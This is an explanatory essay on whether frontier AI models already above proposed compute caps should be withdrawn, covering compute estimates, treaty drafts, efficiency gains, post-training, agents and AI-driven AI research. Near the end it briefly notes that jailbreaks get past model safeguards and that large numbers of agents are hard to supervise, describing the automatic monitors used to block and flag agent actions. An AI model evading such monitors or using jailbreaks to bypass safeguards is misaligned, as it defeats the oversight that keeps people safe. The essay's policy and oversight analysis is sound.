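# Whether already-deployed frontier AI models are dangerous enough to withdraw

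## Compute caps and the AI models already above them

A compute cap is a legal limit on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train a new artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several groups want states to agree on one, mainly to stop companies from building AI that humans could not control. If states did agree, people would already be relying on models that nobody could lawfully train any more when the cap took effect. Programmers would be using them to write software, and security teams would be using them to search their own networks for vulnerabilities. The cap alone would not settle whether these models are dangerous enough to take away from their users.

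An above-cap model is one that a developer trained before a compute cap took effect, using more compute than the cap allows. Most above-cap models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Letting above-cap models stay in use because they predate the cap is called grandfathering.

### What a cap counts

An AI model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Most of the training happens in pre-training, when the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and the training software repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour using smaller, more selective material, such as worked examples and human ratings of answers. When someone later types a question, a computer runs the finished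 weights to produce an answer, which is called inference.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second, the usual measure of a chip's performance, would be the car's speed.

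Training compute can be estimated by hand. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a large public database of AI models, and its methods page, *Estimation*, gives the usual rule that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training run. Reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 operations, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. When a developer doesn't publish those figures, Epoch can multiply the number of chips by the training time and the chips' top speed, then take 30–50% of the result, because large training runs rarely achieve more than that share of top speed.

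Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a model. But a popular model answers so many questions that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the law article. A cap on training compute doesn't limit inference, so a model already above the cap can keep answering questions indefinitely unless another rule stops it.

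### Where proposals and laws draw the line

The lowest of the three main compute thresholds comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted for MIRI's governance team, proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban all training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would limit how far anyone could upgrade an old model. The treaty would allow current models to stay in use.

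The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^25, but allows training above it. The law presumes that a general-purpose model over the threshold carries "systemic risk", and the company behind it must notify the European Commission within two weeks but may contest the label, as the Commission's page on *Article 52* explains. Companies must also evaluate these models, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and protect against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model since 2 August 2026.

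Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, puts the cap at 10^27 FLOP in the appendixes to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Companies would have to register any run above 10^25 FLOP. The proposal would bar both training and deploying models above the cap until an international agreement lifts it, and would limit inference to 10^20 FLOP per second.

| Line | Origin | Status | Effect above the line |
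|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues, for MIRI | Draft treaty | Ban on new training |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Law in force | Duties for the developer; training stays legal |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human | Proposal | Ban on training and deployment |

Aguirre's cap allows a thousand times as much computation as MIRI's, though the exponents make the two look closer. Only a few models exceed Aguirre's cap, while many exceed MIRI's.

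Whether a model exceeds a compute cap also depends on how its compute is counted, and there is no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* counts this way, but notes that OpenAI probably spent more on developing GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. The EU's rule also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Aguirre's method is broader still. When a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, his method adds the large model's training compute to the small model's total. A distilled model that fits on a laptop could therefore be below a cap by one method and above it by another.

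### How many models lie above each line

The best count of models above a compute threshold is for the EU's, which is 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. The first was OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023. The count dates from mid-2025 and is now well out of date. It also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training at the time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* found that roughly two new models a month passed the threshold during 2024, each costing tens of millions of dollars to train. If that pace held, the total would be nearing 70 by the end of 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

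The number of models above MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were likely above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. The number above 10^24 is somewhere between that figure and the 33 above 10^25, so at least dozens of models exceed MIRI's threshold by now. All these counts treat a base model and its later variants as one model. The Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, for example, count once because the developer made R1 by post-training V3. A withdrawal order would have to name products, and there are many more products than models in these counts.

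The first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. At the time, Epoch projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Epoch knows of no model above 10^27 FLOP. The largest training run it has recorded is for Grok 4, also from xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

That "none" is not very reliable, because the evidence leaves out the newest models. Epoch AI's table of August 2026 has no compute figures for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the first two are among the most capable models listed. One outside estimate, from the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with more safeguards, so on this estimate both would be above every line in the table.

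Another LessWrong page, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives the reasoning behind guesses of this sort, and the six-times rule is enough to check it. If the best use of compute is about 120 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP calls for about 1.2 trillion parameters active on each token. A model that size probably has 5 to 10 trillion parameters in all, since most large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model code-named Spud are plausibly the first models that big. The calculation shows that a 10^27 FLOP run would make sense for models of that size, but it is much weaker evidence that either company carried one out.

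### How far to trust the estimates

Even where Epoch does give a number, the margin is wide. It grades its records by how far off they may be, and each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval: a factor of 3 either way for "Confident", 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". Applied to four models in the August 2026 table, the grades give these ranges:

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Grade | 90% range (FLOP) |
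|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 9.7 × 10^23 to 9.7 × 10^25 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 |

Grok 4 is almost certainly above the EU's line and may or may not be above Aguirre's. GPT-5 is above MIRI's, and beyond that the range leaves nearly everything open. (The ranges may be somewhat too wide. The grade reflects the shakiest of up to three recorded values, which are compute, parameters and size of the training data, so the compute figure is sometimes firmer than its label.)

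The weakest estimates rely on test scores. When a company publishes nothing useful, Epoch looks at how well the model does on standard tests and estimates its compute from what other models needed to do as well. When Epoch tested this method on models whose true compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that size can put a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method returned 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Of the 33 models in Epoch's count, only nine have its "high-precision" label and eight have no figure.

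So no government could use public data to list the models above a compute cap. It would need the developers' own records, and the EU's notification requirement is one way to get them.

Even with better records, compute would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Epoch also combines many test results into a single capability score. GPT-4o used an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and its November 2024 version scores 129. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used about a quarter of that compute and scores 150, the same as GPT-5. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold catches older, weaker models and misses newer, stronger ones. The law article recommends using a compute threshold to select models for closer examination. That seems right for models already in use, since knowing that a model exceeds the threshold is very little help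 in deciding whether to withdraw it.

### Degrees of withdrawal

"Taking a model out of service" can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. From mildest to strongest:

1. Tighter safeguards. Everyone keeps access, but the developer refuses more kinds of request, filters more of what goes in and comes out, or watches accounts more closely. Fable 5 had extra blocks of this kind on biology and cybersecurity from its first day.
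2. Access for approved users only. The developer turns the general public away and serves customers it has vetted. Anthropic chose this for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026: it judged the jump in capability too large for general release and gave the model to a limited set of partners for defensive security work.
3. Suspension. Access stops until somebody resolves a stated problem, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.
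4. Permanent retirement. The developer stops offering the model for good but keeps the weights. Companies do this all the time with old models, for ordinary commercial reasons.
5. Deletion of the weights. The developer destroys every copy it holds.

Withdrawal in the full sense begins with suspension, the first step at which all users lose the model. Retirement and deletion look the same to the public, but a retired model still exists. Its developer can go on using it internally or bring it back, and a thief can steal it. Deletion removes those possibilities. A company that regretted deleting a model could normally pay to train it again, but under a compute cap that training run would be illegal, so deletion would be close to irreversible.

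The later steps also assume that the developer controls all the copies, which isn't true of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Meta cannot recall Llama 3.1-405B, which it published in 2024 and which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and no court can order it to. In 2024 nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* had downloadable weights, but most of those took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, below all three caps. Open-weight models have since grown, and Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, are all above 10^24. A good part of the models above MIRI's cap can therefore no longer be recalled, though no known open-weight model comes close to Aguirre's cap.

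Governments would still have some leverage over the commercial use of such models. Most people who use a large open-weight model rent access from a hosting company because running it themselves would require expensive hardware. Epoch's table, for example, lists Kimi K2.5 as served by Fireworks, an American host that had no part in making it. A government could order Fireworks to stop serving the model, but copies on private machines would keep working, and their owners could train the safeguards out of them.

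## Does a compute cap judge existing models or only limit new ones?

Most drafts of a compute cap are rules about training runs. A developer may not start a run that would pass the cap, and if everyone obeys, the forbidden model never comes into being. An above-cap model that people have been using for two years is a different case, and there is a short argument that the cap has no bearing on it:

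1. The purpose of a cap is to stop anyone from building systems more capable than today's.
2. The cap counts training compute because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.
3. A model already in use does exist, so people can test it directly.
4. Exceeding the cap is therefore no evidence that an existing model must go.

The second premise comes almost directly from Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty. They would prefer to limit training based on what the finished system can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it, so they use computing resources as a proxy. That reason for using a proxy no longer applies once the model is finished.

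The argument is mostly right, but its conclusion is slightly overstated and its first premise was easier to defend in 2025 than it is now.

### How the treaty drafts handle existing models

The bans in MIRI's draft apply to training and post-training, not to running a finished model. The draft does forbid anyone to deploy artificial superintelligence, but it defines superintelligence by ability, as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and not by compute. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that people have legitimate reasons to continue running existing versions of ChatGPT. They describe the whole design as an attempt to keep the safe use of existing models without the risks of further advances.

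However, the draft would allow only small adjustments to old models, not large upgrades. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. By the drafters' figures, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would reach the limit in about ten weeks. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines post-training the same way.

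The drafters give two reasons for sparing old models. The first is that the models seem safe enough to use. The second is that many of the 50 to 100 models that were already above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 are open-weight and can't be recalled. The second reason doesn't apply to a model that runs only on its developer's servers, such as Claude Fable 5, so the case for sparing it depends entirely on the model being safe enough.

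*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), the oldest and harshest of these drafts, would have states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. The text has no exemption for existing systems. Read literally, it would have outlawed GPT-4 on the day it came into force, and made it illegal to possess any open-weight model above the cap. It isn't clear that Miotti intended this, since the paper's abstract describes the cap only as a ban on development. A separate article on emergency plans, which sets no compute threshold, would require states to practise stopping the spread of a dangerous model, for example by cutting off the interface through which other software uses it.

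States would review Miotti's threshold every year, and the paper predicts that they would lower it as algorithms improve. Because Miotti's wording bans possession, each reduction would outlaw more old models, even though their abilities had not changed. If the cap applied only to training, a lower threshold would affect only later training runs.

Appendixes B and D of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* don't mention models released before the compute cap, and they can be read differently on whether those models could stay in use. Appendix B, an example of how to introduce the cap, starts with the US government asking companies to stop new training runs that might exceed it, which suggests that existing models could stay. Appendix D, which sorts models into risk tiers, contains the ban on deployment, which could require companies to withdraw existing models.

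Aguirre's limit on inference would apply to existing models whichever appendix governs. The limit is roughly the computing speed of 100,000 H100 chips at full capacity. But it only restricts how fast a model runs, so an operator can comply by using fewer chips. For most models below the cap, Aguirre would make deployment depend on what the model can do. A model that is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need independent audits and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low.

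The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause on training general systems more powerful than GPT-4. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, or is expected to be more capable. An international agency would have to approve each deployment, and could approve only models without dangerous capabilities. The proposal doesn't address models already deployed. If continuing to offer an old model counts as deployment, every model in use would need the agency's approval, whatever its compute; otherwise, all of them could stay in use without it.

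*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several of these proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty's compute threshold is only an "initial filter" for finding models that may be risky. Government AI safety institutes would then audit those models, and states would have to pause development of any model found to pose an unacceptable risk. The proposal does not mention withdrawing a model after release, although the audits would produce the kind of evidence a withdrawal order needs.

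So only Miotti's text clearly covers existing models based on their compute, and perhaps unintentionally. The other texts either exempt existing models or are unclear about them.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues cite two precedents to show that a treaty can set a limit below what states already have. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and listed by name the ships to be scrapped. The 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Because both treaties got rid of existing weapons, they are awkward precedents for a compute cap that spares existing AI models.

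The best reply is that training compute is a proxy for danger, while tonnage and warheads were not. A battleship's size accounts for much of its danger, and an inspector can measure it on the finished ship. Training compute is a fact about how a model was made. The drafters also cite a closer precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons to hinder the development of bigger warheads but left existing warheads in place.

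### A worked example of the proxy failing

Compute is a poor guide to finished models partly because developers need less of it every year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year (2^(12/8)), usually rounded to three.

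If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer in 2026 can match a 2024 model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP using 3 × 10^25 ÷ 3^2, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that withdraws every model above 10^25 FLOP would remove the 2024 model but permit the equally capable 2026 one, so anyone using the first to do harm could switch to the second.

A compute cap applied to existing models could remove the weaker of two models released within a year of each other. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours to train (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), and DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million. The software developer Simon Willison made this comparison on his weblog, where he also quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's judgement that DeepSeek-V3 looked like the stronger model. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would remove Llama but leave DeepSeek-V3, which was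 trained with about 3 × 10^24.

The threefold figure is doubtful. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of threefold or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that presents its author's own views, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from post-training. It fits a line to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and gets 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It forecasts about twentyfold for the following year. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought the post's estimate was too high but agreed that threefold was too low.

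For the example, it makes surprisingly little difference who is right:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the figure comes from | FLOP needed in 2026 to match the 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.0 × 10^23 |
| 20 times | MIRI's forecast | 7.5 × 10^22 |
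| 50 times | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Every figure in the last column is below 10^25. At a rate of tenfold or faster, the matching model is also below MIRI's cap of 10^24, so a developer could seek approval to train it even under the strictest of these treaties.

"Matching" here means getting the same scores on tests. Epoch AI notes that developers can tune their models to do well on tests without the gains carrying over to real work, so the newer model may not equal the older one in practice.

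Efficiency might also improve more slowly under a cap, because some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. In one study that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in small runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. If developers can't scale up, they may never get some of those gains. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to change the pace of innovation dramatically. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also predicts that AI will keep improving under a cap, because data and algorithms will keep getting better.

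MIRI's draft treaty tries to deal with this by also restricting research on more efficient training. If that worked, it would hold back later efficient models, but those that developers trained before the treaty would still exist.

### What testing can settle

People can test an existing model, but how much they learn from the tests is less certain. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers regard evaluations as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can shift the results considerably, and nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI might cause harm. In 2024 the UK's AI safety institute wrote that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. PauseAI, which would make deployment depend on evaluations, also warns that evaluations alone are not enough.

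Test results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model can answer hard questions about biology without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti wants more conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can complete a dangerous task with the model's help. Such trials require a finished model, which supports the third premise. But a government that has only tested whether a model can answer questions doesn't yet know much about whether to withdraw it.

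This is also why the argument's conclusion is slightly too strong. Among models of the same generation, more training compute tends to mean more ability, and more ability can mean more risk, so a model's compute is some evidence of how risky it is. That evidence would be redundant only if tests were perfect, and a very large model is more likely than a small one to have an ability that nobody thought to test for. This is a good reason to test the large model more thoroughly but a weak reason to withdraw it, and the case for withdrawal gets weaker every year as smaller models catch up.

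An existing model also has a record of what people have done with it, which an untrained model lacks. This record is most useful for judging common harms, because a model that has been used for two years without serious incident could still cause a rare catastrophe later.

The second premise also leaves out part of the appeal of compute. AI chips are physical objects from a handful of suppliers, so governments can find and count them, and a FLOP figure is easier to enforce than a panel's opinion of a model. That might be a reason to use the figure for existing models too, since it could avoid endless disputes about evaluations. Finke discusses a similar choice about the conditions for relaxing a cap. Conditions that are easy to verify usually track the real risk badly, and Finke would put accuracy first. That seems even more sensible for existing models, since outsiders' estimates of their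 training compute are too rough to make the figure easy to verify.

### Models of 2025 and models of 2026

Scher and colleagues tolerate existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable enough to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They say governments must control inference as well as training if someone has trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm through inference. They say the same of a system that can do a substantial part of AI development, because it could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for a shortage of chips.

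GPT-5, which scores 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, came out that month. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. That gap is about three-quarters of the gap between the late-2024 GPT-4o and GPT-5. "Existing models" therefore now includes systems much more capable than any available to the drafters, though the index doesn't measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Some older models have also gained abilities since release through post-training and better tools.

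So a treaty in 2027 could not copy the 2025 judgement that existing models are safe enough to keep. Somebody would have to make that judgement again, from tests of the models then in use. The argument would keep its structure, because its third premise recommends such testing, but its conclusion could change. The drafters more or less expected this. They write that their agreement would probably be enough if states adopted it soon, but that delay could make the technical situation worse.

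Even for a model that crossed one of their two thresholds, Scher and colleagues call for controls on inference, which are milder than withdrawal. Such controls are hard to build. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow cables and be fairly sure that a data centre was only running finished models. But this wouldn't show whether the models were giving harmless or dangerous answers, which requires monitoring what users ask for. Many companies already do this, for example to catch people seeking help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues consider it unclear whether the monitoring is comprehensive.

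One rule in the draft could become a way to withdraw deployed models. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that chips are not being used for prohibited activities, the owner must switch the chips off. The main prohibited activity is large-scale training. If states also prohibited dangerous inference, and nobody could verify that the chips weren't being used for it, the same rule would shut down the models running on them.

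### If states set the cap low because they fear present models

MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is below the level of today's models, but it need not contradict the first premise, which assumes that a cap is about systems more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, to leave room for error. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, and that better algorithms will make 10^24 FLOP go further each year. A model just above the cap may therefore be perfectly safe, and several good models of 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, were in that range.

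But if states choose a low cap because they believe present models are already too dangerous, the first premise is false and grandfathering makes little sense. It would leave a dangerous model in service while the cap forbade anyone to build a copy.

But such a belief must rest on evidence, presumably about what particular models have done or have shown they can do. If that evidence is good, it is sufficient reason to withdraw those models regardless of how many FLOP their training used, and it applies equally to any model with the same abilities that was trained with less compute.

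This reply is weaker against someone who distrusts the tests. A government might believe that frontier models have dangerous abilities that no present test can find, so a clean result would not reassure it. The disagreement is then about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by Miotti and Akash Wasil that developers should have to supply positive evidence of safety, as companies in other high-risk industries do. Under that standard, a model already in use would be withdrawn unless its developer could supply such evidence. Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can yet provide the ideal form of it, an account of how the system reaches its conclusions, and would accept broader risk assessments for now. A strict version of their standard would still remove a great many models, but for lack of proof, and a small model with strong abilities would need that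 proof as much as a large one.

Another complaint is that grandfathering is unfair, because a company that finished its model a month before the cap keeps its product while a rival that was a month behind may not build an equivalent. The rule treats them differently because the finished model can be tested, whereas the unbuilt one might turn out more capable than its developer planned. MIRI's draft softens the rule slightly by letting its technical body authorise particular runs above the cap for activities that the body considers safe.

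The unfairness would also give developers a reason to hurry. Finke worries that companies expecting a cap to expire would use the wait to prepare for a burst of development. A cap that exempts every model finished before it takes effect would encourage the same burst earlier, during treaty negotiations. The simplest remedy is to exempt only models released before an earlier date, such as the day negotiations opened. Anything finished after that would have to pass a review to stay in use.

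## How a deployed model can become more dangerous after training

A review of this kind would show a government how dangerous a model was on the day of the test, but the model could become more dangerous later. Its developer can train it further, programmers can connect it to better software, and anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it or let it work longer on each task. Users also get better at drawing out what it can do.

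In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated the size of some of these effects in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a "compute-equivalent gain", meaning how many times more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same result. Most of the techniques they surveyed gave more than a fivefold gain, and some gave more than a twentyfold gain. By that measure, a fivefold gain would make a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold. But each gain applied only to particular tests, so multiplying several of them together would be a mistake.

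### Further post-training

Much of the recent gain from post-training comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 measures the effect unusually cleanly because one experimental version, R1-Zero, started from the V3 base model and had no other post-training. During reinforcement learning, its average score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

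A limit on pretraining would not account for any of these changes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies slow down at agreed levels of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any post-training, along with other measurements. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Judged by loss alone, V3's base model and R1-Zero would therefore count as equals.

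Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the industry's best score on Epoch's capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. This is weaker evidence than the R1-Zero result because developers were also releasing new base models throughout this period.

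Post-training probably raises some dangers faster than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of the four measures of progress it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. A program can also score thousands of attempts to break into a computer each day, because each attempt either works or fails, but it can't do the same for most of the laboratory work involved in making a biological weapon.

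### Tools, agent software and more inference

An agent is a model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as searching the web or executing code, see the results, and decide what to do next. The software can be short, and anyone with access to the model can improve the software without changing the model's weights. Good written instructions help too. In early tests, instructions written by people for a particular kind of job raised agents' success rate by about 16 percentage points.

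Epoch AI's fourth measure suggests how much the conditions a model works under matter. On a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, progress didn't speed up. Epoch thinks this may be because developers haven't been training their models for such limited conditions. It also warns that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

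A user can spend more inference on a task by having the model attempt it many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 1% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true gain is smaller. The user also needs some way to recognise a success, which is easier in hacking than in biology.

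Letting a model reason for longer has a similar effect. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on its visual puzzles at two computation settings. The score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when the model used 172 times as much computation. That much computation was expensive, so a government or a rich company could afford it more easily than a lone criminal could.

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws with training-compute thresholds are poorly suited to dangers that emerge after training. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates "models", but the danger may increasingly come from the systems and agents that people build with them.

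### Many copies, and users who learn

Once a model exists, a company can run more copies for only the cost of inference, and can add them far faster than it can hire people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a team of nine Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in a research problem. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This was one experiment on a problem with a clear score, so it doesn't show that nine agents outperform two people in general.

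Large numbers of agents are also harder to supervise. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Anthropic relies on automatic monitors. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's figures, reports that one monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. Another monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human. A customer running thousands of copies of a model may have no comparable monitoring.

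People also learn to get more from a model they already have. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an Anthropic study of its programming agent Claude Code, found that the longest sessions without human intervention grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. The study concludes that existing models can work more independently than their users let them.

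Some users learn jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that jailbreaks for frontier models were still relatively easy to find. A new jailbreak can suddenly give many more people access to dangerous abilities the model already has.

A clean test result therefore goes out of date. A government that wants to rely on one should test the model with the best agent software and plenty of inference compute, and repeat the test as the software improves.

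### When existing models do AI research

The most serious version of this problem involves AI research. If people use above-cap models to find more efficient algorithms, developers can train stronger models below the cap. Leaving the old models in place would then weaken the cap, even if they never harmed anyone directly.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI already does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is the origin of a widely repeated estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. IT之家 explains the method:

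1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew out about 15,000 model-development tasks.
2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude grader placed the work on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

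"Led" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level request and a human only supervises. None of the work reached AL5, but over 90% was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

The estimate has obvious weaknesses. Claude models judged Claude's contribution at a single company, and Anthropic calls the index a prototype that needs independent checking. The 26% is also Claude's share of the work, rather than a measure of how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ (1 − 0.26)). Help with the remaining work could push that higher.

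An outside group has tried to measure the speed-up directly. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Range |
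|---|---|---|
| Overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same index, with other ways of analysing it | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, AI helps mainly by assisting researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

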